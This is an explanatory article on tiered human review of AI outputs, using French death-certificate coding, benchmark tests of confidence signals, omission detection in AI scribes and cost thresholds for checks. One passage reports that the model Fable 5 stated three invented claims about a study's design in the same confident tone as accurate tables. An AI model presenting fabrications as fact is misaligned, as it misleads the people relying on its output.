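# Human-in-the-loop triage of AI outputs: how tiered review trades checking effort against remaining errors

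## What tiered review is and how its effort and errors are counted

Tiered review is a way of checking AI outputs when there are too many for people to check them all. An organisation sorts the outputs by how likely each one is to be wrong, by how much harm an error would do, or by both, and then gives each group no human check, a spot check or a full check. Statistical agencies do this when they code death certificates and injury reports, and so do research teams that label text or extract data with language models. The aim is to save human work without making the final product worse. Whether a scheme achieves this depends largely on how many errors remain after review and what share of errors reviewers catch, which many studies leave out.

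### From output to release: French death certificates

When someone dies in France, a doctor describes the causes in free text on the death certificate. CépiDc, the causes-of-death centre at the health research institute Inserm, codes the text using the International Classification of Diseases. It also selects the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the events leading to death. If a certificate lists cardiorespiratory arrest, pleural effusion, lung metastases and breast cancer, the underlying cause is breast cancer.

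*Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023* (Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues, 2025) covers the 640,000 deaths the centre handled for that year. A rule-based expert system coded about 399,000 certificates, and another 13,000 deaths had no certificate. The remaining 228,000 or so certificates were left for human coders or a neural network. Most of these had wording that did not match the system's dictionary. Coudin and Robert (2024), in *Les statistiques sur les causes de décès*, write that the centre mixes methods to get the best overall coding quality within the production deadlines.

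The network made a first prediction for every certificate that the expert system had rejected. A second model then produced the *quality signal*, a number available before any human check that should predict whether an output is wrong. Here it was the estimated probability that the network's underlying cause matched the one that the expert system and human coders alone would have assigned in a traditional campaign. Other schemes use a model's own confidence, which *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes as the dominant approach when people and language models label data together. That paper's framework instead uses agreement between independent models.

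A signal is well *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that outputs scored 90% are right 90% of the time. A poorly calibrated signal may still rank outputs correctly, which is enough for a coder who only wants to know which certificate to open next, but a manager who wants to read an error rate off the score needs good calibration.

A *tier* is a group of outputs that get the same level of checking, and a *threshold* is a cut-off on the quality signal that decides which tier an output goes to. CépiDc's coders started with the lowest scores in each category of a standard European list of causes of death and worked upwards until an estimated 94% of the codes in every category agreed with what a traditional campaign would have given. This took 9,519 certificates. Reaching 95% took 4,599 more, 96% another 7,743, and 97% another 12,593. Yes-or-no decisions usually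 need two thresholds, because a score near 0 indicates as much confidence as a score near 1. Muric and Minton (2026) analyse this arrangement, in which reviewers check the outputs that score between the two thresholds, in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*.

The *verification rate* is the share of a tier's outputs that a person checks. For CépiDc, it was meant to be 100% for the certificates with the lowest scores and close to zero for the rest, apart from random draws. *Automated Quality Assessment for LLM-Based Complex Qualitative Coding* (2025) proposes three tiers with intermediate rates of 15%, 60% and 95%.

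To *auto-accept* an output is to release it without a human check, and *coverage* is the share of all outputs that an organisation auto-accepts. CépiDc released the network's codes for about 133,000 certificates, or 58% of those the expert system had left over, and nearly all of these codes were unchecked. Coverage can change a lot over time. In the US survey of workplace injuries and illnesses, software assigned 26% of the occupation codes for 2014, 90% for 2019, 65% for 2020 and 89% for 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*.

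*Verification effort* is the human work of checking outputs. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer detects and corrects. It depends partly on what the reviewer sees. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites earlier research in which annotators who saw a language model's labels felt more confident but worked no faster, and tended to defer to the model. CépiDc's coders have less to defer to, because their software displays the network's predicted underlying cause but not the associated causes. So when they check a certificate the network has coded, in practice they code it again from scratch.

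The last element is the *audit sample*, a random sample of outputs, including auto-accepted ones, that people check to estimate the error rate. Without one, the error rate of the unchecked outputs is unknown. About 47,000 of the 95,000 certificates that CépiDc's staff coded by hand came from random draws, which also supply data for training and testing the network. A small audit leaves the error rate uncertain. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 data elements with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35. They also reviewed 24 random elements from the remainder and confirmed all 24. A sample of 24 with no errors is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to about 12%.

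### Likely errors and harmful errors

A quality signal measures how likely an error is, not how much it would matter. CépiDc therefore uses a second kind of triage, in which experts code "sensitive" deaths by hand however confident the network is. These are deaths with a mention of HIV or AIDS, maternal deaths, and certain deaths of children under 15. There were 2,890 such certificates in 2023, 77 of them for maternal deaths. A dozen wrong codes among those 77 would badly distort the maternal mortality figures, but the same number would barely affect the figures for cancer, which accounts for more than a quarter of French deaths.

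Neither kind of triage is adequate alone. If an organisation sorts only by likelihood, it will auto-accept some outputs where errors are rare but very harmful. If it sorts only by harm, reviewers will spend their time on important outputs that are nearly all correct, while many less harmful errors go through. The value of a check depends on the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause, and most real schemes approximate this product with a signal plus a list of exceptions. CépiDc also partly accounts for harm in the signal-driven part by setting a separate precision target for each category, which stops the coders from neglecting rare diseases in favour of common ones.

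### Counting the errors that remain

Suppose that reviewers pick the outputs to check at random within each tier. *Residual error*, the share of all final outputs that are still wrong after review, is then

R = Σ sᵢ × eᵢ × (1 − vᵢ × c)

where sᵢ is tier i's share of all outputs, eᵢ its error rate before review, vᵢ its verification rate, and c the catch rate. The product vᵢ × c is the chance that an error both comes before a reviewer and gets corrected. If reviewers are better at spotting errors in some tiers than in others, each tier needs its own c.

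This example has 10,000 outputs in three tiers, with 600 errors among them. The 70% catch rate in the last column is an assumption, and measuring the actual rate would require experiments on reviewers.

| Tier | Outputs | Error rate | Errors | Verification rate | Checks | Errors nobody checks | Errors reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 5% | 300 | 57 | 1 |
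| Medium risk | 3,000 | 8% | 240 | 50% | 1,500 | 120 | 36 |
| High risk | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 6% | 600 | 28% | 2,800 | 177 | 127 |

Perfect reviewers would leave only the 177 errors in outputs that nobody checks, a residual error rate of 1.8%. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors in the outputs they check would miss another 127, leaving about 304 errors, or 3.0%. Other ways of using human effort give the following results.

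| Review plan | Checks | Errors left, perfect reviewers | Errors left, 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checking | 2,800 | 432 | 482 |
| Tiered review | 2,800 | 177 | 304 |
| Checking everything | 10,000 | 0 | 180 |

The quality signal accounts for the gap between the first two rows. In the example, 28% of the effort lets a reviewer see 28% of the errors under random checking and 70.5% under tiered review. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a paper on correcting two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic, plots the same comparison as an "accuracy–human effort curve", with the share of correct items on one axis and the share that a person has reviewed on the other. Reviewing in random order gives a straight line, while a good signal gives a curve that rises steeply at first. CépiDc's advantage was roughly similar. Boulet and colleagues estimate that recoding a certificate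 the AI had singled out improved agreement 2.1 times as much as recoding a random one.

The catch rate matters about as much as the tiers do. Raising it from 70% to 80% would remove another 42 errors without any extra checks. At a 70% catch rate, reviewers would need about 755 more checks in the medium-risk tier to remove as many. Studies that assume perfect reviewers, as Muric and Minton do for simplicity, therefore tend to make tiered review look better than it is.

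The formula has no term for correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, and counting them can change which method leaves fewer errors. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs they check. Tiered review then adds about 48 new errors, for a total of 351. Full review covers all 9,400 correct outputs and adds 188, for a total of 368. With these numbers, full review leaves more errors than tiered review once reviewers wrongly change more than about 1.8% of the correct outputs they check.

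Counting checks can overstate the effort saved, because the outputs a signal flags for review are often the hard ones. The tiered plan in the example requires 72% fewer checks than checking everything. But if a low-risk check takes one minute, a medium-risk check two and a high-risk check three, the plan takes 6,300 minutes instead of 15,000, a saving of 58%. Muric and Minton count review load in items, one unit per review, but counts in time are better where they exist.

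Many papers report *selective risk*, the error rate among auto-accepted outputs only. In the example it is 177 errors in 7,200 unchecked outputs, or 2.5%, regardless of how many errors reviewers catch in the outputs they check. Selective risk can improve even when most of the remaining errors are among the checked outputs. If reviewers checked all of the two riskier tiers and none of the low-risk tier, selective risk would drop to 1%, but at a 70% catch rate the residual error would be 2.2%. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) propose "generalized risk", the share of all outputs that are both wrong and auto-accepted, which is 1.8% in the example. It equals residual error when reviewers are perfect. They consider selective risk suitable for telling a patient how far to trust one accepted prediction, but unsuitable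 for judging a system across many thresholds.

In the French data, the disagreement rate depends heavily on the denominator. Boulet and colleagues simulated the 2023 process on 958,679 certificates with known codes. The simulation put the underlying cause in a different category from the one a traditional campaign would have given for 2.1% of all certificates, and for 5.2% of those that people would once have coded. Because the simulation in effect counts every recoded certificate as correct, all the disagreements fall on the 246,509 certificates that the network alone coded, and the rate among those works out to about 8%.

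Selective risk became prominent through an older problem, in which a machine could decline to answer. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading degraded print as a statistical decision. The designer could minimise either the expected loss from the system's decisions or the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the optimum rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections. El-Yaniv and Wiener recast the idea in 2010 as selective classification, which *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes in terms of risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv then extended it to deep neural networks with a high-probability bound on selective risk, according to the history in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*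 (2026). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes versions of the problem that assign a penalty to rejection from those that set a limit on risk or coverage. Selective risk and coverage describe the outputs the machine accepts and do not measure what a person does with those it rejects.

### Two meanings of "no loss of quality"

An organisation that promises to cut checking with no loss of quality may mean that the result will be as good as full human review, or that residual error will stay below a fixed limit, such as 2%. A scheme can meet one of these standards and fail the other. At a 70% catch rate, the tiered plan in the example leaves 304 errors against 180 for full review, so it fails the first standard, but it would easily meet a fixed limit of 5%. Even full review would fail a limit of 1.5%.

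The first standard is hard to meet. If reviewers have the same catch rate under both plans and never spoil a correct output, tiered review can at best tie with full review, and only when the unchecked outputs contain no errors. In the example, reviewers would have to catch 99.3% of the errors they see to match full review with a 70% catch rate. A claim that tiered review equals or beats full review therefore needs a further explanation, such as reviewers concentrating better on a shorter queue or making fewer mistaken corrections.

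The quality of the original human work also matters. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, reports that when two experts at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics coded the same injury narratives, they agreed about 70% of the time. A short narrative might describe a sanitation worker who slips on a wet gym floor and fractures an arm, and the coder assigns codes for the occupation, injury, body part, event and source. *Bayesian decision support for coding occupational injury data* estimated that software plus human review of 26% of such cases would reach 86.5% accuracy, assuming well-trained reviewers. The original human coding had scored between 73% and 86.8%. Tiered review would therefore succeed if the goal is to match human coding, but it would still leave more than one case in eight wrong.

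In slides from 2019, the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a way to choose a threshold without treating human codes as the truth. Staff try a threshold, use the human code wherever the software's code does not meet it, and compare the combined result with a gold standard. They repeat this until they find the threshold with the best overall quality. This can show that the software codes some cases better than people do, whereas a comparison with ordinary human coding would count those cases as software errors.

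CépiDc's target combines the two standards. At least 97% of the codes in every category must be right, which is a fixed limit, but a code counts as right if it falls in the same category that a traditional campaign would have produced. Overall agreement in the simulation was 97.9%, but 11 categories missed the target. Boulet and colleagues suggest that chance in the sampling and shifts between categories may explain the misses, but they have not yet calculated the margins of error.

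## Benchmark tests of the signals that pick outputs for review

In the worked example above, the quality signal let reviewers see 70.5% of the errors with 28% of the effort. Benchmarks can show how close real signals come to this, because the researchers know the right answers. They score every output against those answers, sort the outputs by the signal and count how many errors come near the front of the queue.

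### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Good ranking is enough for working through a queue from the worst score upwards, as CépiDc's coders do. According to *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, it is also enough for threshold routing in general. But a rule such as "release everything scored 0.9 or higher" works as intended only if the scores match the actual share of correct outputs. If outputs scored 0.9 are right only 80% of the time, the team will release twice as many errors at that score as it expects.

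Calibrated confidence scores do little to help a reviewer unless they also rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that gets 81% of its answers right would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 81% confidence in every one, but those scores wouldn't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found signals close to this. They had a small open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of which asked for a fact from a given passage. It got 81% right. They then measured how many answers they could auto-accept using each signal while keeping the accepted answers at a target accuracy.

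| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's internal activations | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Classifier reading the question and answer (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya, a ready-made model that outputs a probability | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
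| The same 2B model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three best-calibrated signals could automate almost nothing at 95% accuracy. The probe was poorly calibrated, because its scores were too low, but it could automate 62% of the work with a threshold of 0.53. A manager who insisted on 0.9 would have sent reviewers many answers that did not need checking. The gap in AUROC, between 0.80 and 0.88, looks modest, but the probe's coverage at 95% accuracy was about three times that of its nearest rival, because coverage at such a strict target depends only on how few errors get into the highest scores.

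Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error is miscalibration, resolution is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch used Platt scaling, which fits a curve that maps the probe's scores to the observed accuracy. This cut the probe's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 but left the order of the answers unchanged, and no such rescaling can improve a bad order.

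Thresholds also work less well on new datasets. On six other question-answering datasets, where the model got only 65% right, the answers that the probe scored above 0.5 were 88% accurate, down from 95%. Even with a new threshold chosen on the new data, coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%. A team that changes its task therefore has to test its threshold again.

### How each signal works and where it fails

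**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The usual signal is the average log-probability of the n tokens in the answer:

(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

This uses no extra resources, but it measures how predictable the wording was, and a false statement can be very predictable. It also depends on which tokens are averaged. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the whole output, including formatting and explanation, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Some commercial services do not return token probabilities.

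**Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for a confidence number along with the answer, which works with any model. The 2B model used only eight different values for its 10,705 answers, which left few possible thresholds. Frontier models can do better, but not consistently. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six of them 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers and got 83% right. Reviewing only answers below 90 would have caught none of its 21 errors. The same cut-off would have worked better for Anthropic's Fable 5, sending 26 answers, about a fifth of the total, to review, including 8 of its 13 errors. These numbers are small, and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong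 because of details such as date formats.

Other tests on recent models are just as mixed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state its odds on each. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, those odds had an AUROC of 0.714, a useful ranking for very hard problems. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age from a text, and for five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. For those five, sending low-confidence answers to reviewers would have been no better than random checking, and for three of them it would have been worse.

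Asking a model for its confidence after it has solved a problem, rather than before, does not reliably help. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic problems fell from 0.767 before solving to 0.695 afterwards, and its calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence open models state changes with the format of the request. Newer models are not always better calibrated either. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the larger models of each generation were better calibrated than the smaller ones, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

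**Agreement across repeated samples** is the share of answers that match the original when the same model answers the question k more times, with some randomness. If six of eight match, the score is 0.75. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics* found that this signal had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but took about ten times as much computing. The signal fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

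**Disagreement between models.** Several models do the same task, and the signal is how widely their answers spread. A common measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of models that gave answer j. Suppose five models each assign an occupation code to a survey response. If four agree and one differs, H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits. The other possible splits give these values:

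| How the five models split | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.97 |
| 3–1–1 | 1.37 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.52 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1.92 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 2.32 |

Five models can produce only seven different scores, or three if the answer is yes or no, so the threshold can move only in large steps. Unanimous outputs all score zero, so the signal cannot rank them for review.

How far to trust a unanimous answer depends on whether the models make mistakes independently. If five models were each wrong 10% of the time, independently, all five would be wrong together once in 100,000 outputs. Real models' mistakes overlap much more than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong and found that they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of benchmark results and 60% on another. The overlap was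 greater between more accurate models, so this problem may grow as models improve. Sánchez's six models also tended to fail on the same items, even though they came from six different companies.

Comparing models can still reveal errors that resampling one model misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that repeated samples mainly expose ambiguity in the data, while differences between models expose the limits of a particular model. It recommends combining the two methods, but warns that comparing models with similar training will understate the uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a version that needs less computation. A second model reads the first one's answer without generating its own, and the signal is how low a probability it assigns to that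 text. This signal did better than the first model's own uncertainty on three benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics.

A second model can act as a judge that reads the input and the output and returns a verdict or a score. How well this works depends heavily on the model used. In the test by Alves and Vermeersch, the 2B model graded its own answers and used only 13 different scores, so its poor results are weak evidence about stronger judges. Even a strong judge may have the same weaknesses as the model it is grading.

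**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the answer is correct. It adds almost no computation per answer, but it needs training examples already marked right or wrong and access to the activations, which customers of closed models do not have. Probes also tend to be specific to their task. When Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, trained probes on one set of financial questions and tested them on another, their AUROC dropped by 0.07 to 0.16, and they usually did worse than simpler signals. A probe on a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing, still reached an AUROC of 0.625, so some of a probe's success comes from surface features of the text.

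**Rule and source checks.** Ordinary software can test whether an output has the right format, whether its totals add up, or whether a quotation appears in the source. These checks are easy to run but catch only some kinds of error. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* found syntax errors in only 29 of the 117 wrong formulas in FOLIO and 3 of the 42 in MALLS. The rest were well formed but had the wrong meaning. A logic solver could also check whether FOLIO's formulas led to the dataset's answer. They did not in 18% of cases, but a mismatch shows only that something is wrong, not which formula to fix.

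Reviewers have to check factual claims against the source, because a citation alone proves little. While Sánchez was preparing the paper, Fable 5 produced accurate tables along with three invented claims about the study's design, all in the same confident tone. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies, challenged them and then checked the source documents. The model's output then described the three claims as invented.

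### Accuracy against the share reviewed

The accuracy–effort curve described earlier follows a simple formula. If accuracy starts at A₀, c is the catch rate and reviewers never spoil a correct output, then accuracy after reviewing a share h is

A(h) = A₀ + (1 − A₀) × c × r(h)

where r(h) is the share of all errors that fall in the reviewed part. In random order r(h) equals h, and a good signal makes it larger.

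In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, two reviewers trained in logic checked 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items by hand and found that about 42% of the formulas in each were wrong. A language model then received each sentence with its formula, answered "yes", "no" or "?" to whether the formula was right, and rewrote the formulas it did not accept. The review queue started with malformed outputs, followed by "?", "no" and finally "yes". With the best model, Gemma 4 31B, accuracy reached 90% after review of 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS. Reaching 90% by checking the original formulas in random order would have required reviewing 76% of them.

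Much of this gain came from the rewriting. The researchers also simulated a reviewer checking, in random order, formulas that the model had written from scratch. To reach 90%, the reviewer had to check 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS, where about 86% of the new formulas were already right before review. Better drafts therefore account for about two-thirds of the saving on MALLS and a quarter of the saving on FOLIO. These shares are approximate because the best scheme edited the existing formulas instead of starting afresh. A team whose model flags errors without fixing them can expect a smaller gain.

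The simulation also assumes that the reviewer corrects every error (c = 1). For 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, the study's own experts initially disagreed about whether the formula was right. At a catch rate of 70%, reviewing all the original FOLIO formulas would raise accuracy to only about 87%, so the random-order line would never reach 90%.

The "yes" verdicts covered about half of each dataset and were more than 97% accurate, so auto-accepting them would halve the review work at a selective risk below 3%. But on a third dataset, whose formulas were all already correct, the model's rewrites lowered accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. When the starting quality is high, it would be safer to let the model flag outputs without changing them.

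### Errors caught on a fixed review budget

Most teams have a set number of reviewers, so they need to know how many errors those reviewers will see. Wang measured this on FinQA, a set of questions that require a calculation from the text and tables of company filings. Three open models each answered about 6,100 questions and got 60% to 70% right.

One signal was P(True), the model's own estimate of whether its answer is true. It comes from showing the model its answer, asking whether it is true or false, and comparing the probabilities of the two replies. Wang compared P(True) with a probe. The table gives the share of all wrong answers that are among the outputs selected for review at each budget.

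| Model | Signal | 10% reviewed | 20% reviewed | 30% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | P(True) | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | Probe | 27% | 45% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | P(True) | 18% | 32% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Probe | 26% | 44% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | P(True) | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 22% | 38% | 51% |

At a 20% budget, the probe's gain was 7.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B (95% interval 3.4 to 11.6) and 12.0 points for Gemma-2-9B (7.6 to 16.6). The probe showed no clear gain for Llama-3.1-8B, where it only matched a classifier that combined P(True) with token probabilities.

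The signals improve final accuracy less than these figures may suggest. Qwen3-8B started at 69.9% accuracy. Perfect reviewers who checked a random 20% of its answers would raise that to 75.9%. If P(True) picked the 20%, accuracy would reach about 81%, and with the probe about 83%. P(True) therefore adds about five points over random selection, and the probe adds two or three more. Even an ideal signal would reach only 89.9%, because 30% of the answers were wrong and reviewers could check only 20%.

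All three models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have, and Wang turned off the reasoning mode of the one that had it. The results also cover only numerical answers. A second benchmark, TAT-QA, produced too few errors to show which signal was better.

Many organisations will have only a much smaller test to rely on. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, which deals with clinical-trial protocols, reports a test in which experts checked GPT-5's decisions about the answer key, not the extraction system's own outputs. For each data element, GPT-5 had compared three candidate answers, one from a person and two from older models, and settled on a final version. The experts confirmed 35 of the 40 least confident items and all 24 random ones.

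The pattern is weak evidence that GPT-5's confidence score works. If the score had nothing to do with correctness, all five errors would still fall among the 40 flagged items rather than the other 24 about 9% of the time. Five errors in 40 are compatible with a true error rate from about 5% to 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take a random sample of about 300 items with no errors. In this test, low confidence did not mean "probably wrong", since seven in eight flagged items needed no correction.

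### Errors made with full confidence

A scheme that sends only doubtful outputs to people will release the errors that a model makes without any sign of doubt. Wang estimated how common these errors are by resampling answers eight times. When all eight samples agreed on a FinQA answer, it was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B got 30% of all answers wrong. Its samples were unanimous on 82% of answers, and accepting those automatically would have released wrong answers equal to 19% of all outputs.

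A probe helps most with these confident errors. At a 20% review budget, P(True) caught between 7% and 23% of them and the probe caught between 26% and 40%, so most still got through. The probe was especially good at finding wrong calculations made from the right figures and answers with the wrong sign.

Frontier models also make confident errors. In the harder version of Sánchez's test, which mixed the relevant documents with irrelevant ones, the six models stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of the wrong answers that came with a confidence score. Under a provisional regrading, this fell to about half. Using several models would have caught some of these errors, but not all. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by four or more models under the original grading, and 14% under the regrading. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but the models'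 failures overlap under both gradings.

Benchmarks could report confident errors separately, as *PolyRoute* (2026) does for models that make routing decisions in twelve languages. One multilingual model made 73 errors, 17 of them at a confidence of 0.9 or more. A less accurate English model made 125 errors, all below 0.9. If outputs at or above 0.9 skipped review, the English model would release fewer errors, though probably also far fewer correct outputs.

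### Omissions

A missing fact is harder to flag than a wrong one because there is no text to score. This matters a lot for AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

One benchmark test used 500 pairs of notes in which one note was complete and the other had a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in 202. Eight versions of a judge model scored the notes against the transcript. They scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when content was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, counting ties as half. Chance is 50%.

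In real use there is no complete version of the note to compare with, and without one, none of the eight designs could pick out notes with omissions at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Fox and colleagues tried different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation, but these mostly changed how many notes the judge flagged without making it better at telling good notes from bad ones.

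Replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a list of specific ones did help. The model lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each is in the note. A multi-step version of this caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt, run with more room for reasoning, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost when there is one note per consultation.

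The rule for turning check results into a flag also affects how many omissions are caught. In the multi-step version, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with omissions contained 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes a note's share. On held-out data, flagging notes whose share fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of those with omissions. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same false alarm rate.

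Even the better of these methods misses most omissions. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 notes lack a fact. The single prompt would flag about 93 notes, of which 37 would have an omission, and the other 63 flawed notes would go out unchecked. It also caught only 7% of omissions when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. The benchmark's thresholds did not carry over to real notes from commercial scribes and needed resetting.

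### One-sided verification

Sometimes the worse mistake is to discard a good output. An AI system may produce hundreds of candidate proofs, only a few of them valid, and there may not be enough mathematicians to read them all. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) let a model discard some candidates and send the rest to experts. This is the reverse of auto-accepting, because the outputs that nobody checks are the rejected ones. They aim to reject as many invalid candidates as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a fixed share of the valid ones, such as 5%.

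The number of expert reviews for each valid solution that survives is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F))

where p is the share of candidates that are valid, T the share of invalid candidates that the model rejects, and F the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. The formula counts only effort. Whether invalid proofs end up in the final output still depends on the experts' catch rate.

One method is to ask a judge model for a verdict many times and reject a candidate if enough of the votes are negative. Nie and colleagues found that extra votes soon stop helping, because they only measure the same flawed judgement more precisely. In their own method, OSVerify, a model first searches the whole solution and smaller parts of it for possible errors. A validator then checks each suspected error several times, and OSVerify rejects the solution if any error looks serious enough. As with omissions,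 a specific question was easier for the model than a general one.

When at most 5% of valid solutions could be rejected, voting removed 38.4% of the invalid solutions to a set of Putnam mathematics competition problems, and OSVerify removed 70.4%. If one candidate in 20 is valid, experts would have to review 20 candidates per valid solution without a filter, 13.3 with voting and 6.9 with OSVerify. On average across the tests, OSVerify left 46% fewer invalid candidates to review than voting did, and training the validator further raised this to 57%.

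These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used for the comparison. They also deliberately used fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate problems too hard for the verifier to solve. The limit on wrong rejections also matters a lot. When it was zero, the untrained version with gpt-oss-120b could not reject any invalid Putnam solutions, so experts would have had to read every solution.

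Nie and colleagues applied the method, with stronger models, to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, although the main results held up after revision.

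## Cost theory: where to put the thresholds

Even a signal that ranks outputs well doesn't determine how far down the queue reviewers should go. Under cost theory, they should stop when the next check would cost more than the losses it is likely to prevent.

### The break-even error rate

A check saves money only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. An organisation should therefore check an output when

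e × c × L > k

where e is the probability that the output is wrong, c the catch rate, L the cost of an error that gets through, and k the cost of a check. The threshold is the error probability at which the two sides are equal, k / (c × L).

Suppose a check costs 2 euros and an error costs 50 euros. With perfect reviewers, the threshold is 2 / 50, or 4%. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, it rises to 2 / (0.8 × 50), or 5%. At a catch rate of 50% it is 8%.

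Weaker reviewers should check less, even though they leave more errors behind. A check costs 2 euros however good the reviewer is. If an output has a 4.5% chance of being wrong, a check by a perfect reviewer prevents 2.25 euros of expected losses, while a check by a reviewer who catches 80% of errors prevents 1.80 euros. The errors that weak reviewers miss are a good reason to train them or improve the model, but buying more of the same checks would lose money.

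Mistaken corrections raise the threshold further. If reviewers wrongly change a share f of the correct outputs they check, and a new error costs as much as an old one, the threshold becomes (k/L + f) / (c + f). With an 80% catch rate and f at 2%, the threshold is 7.3% instead of 5%. Fixing an error also takes time, so L should be the cost of finding it late minus the cost of fixing it during review.

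### Two thresholds for yes-or-no decisions

For a yes-or-no question, the signal is usually p, the probability that the answer is yes. If the machine gives the more likely answer, it is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). At the prices above, and if reviewers make no mistakes, they should therefore check every output with p between 0.04 and 0.96. This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states this rule using a single number, the cost of a rejection relative to that of an error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, adds that this ratio must be below 0.5, because otherwise guessing is cheaper. When an error costs 50 euros, a check must therefore cost less than 25 euros to be worthwhile.

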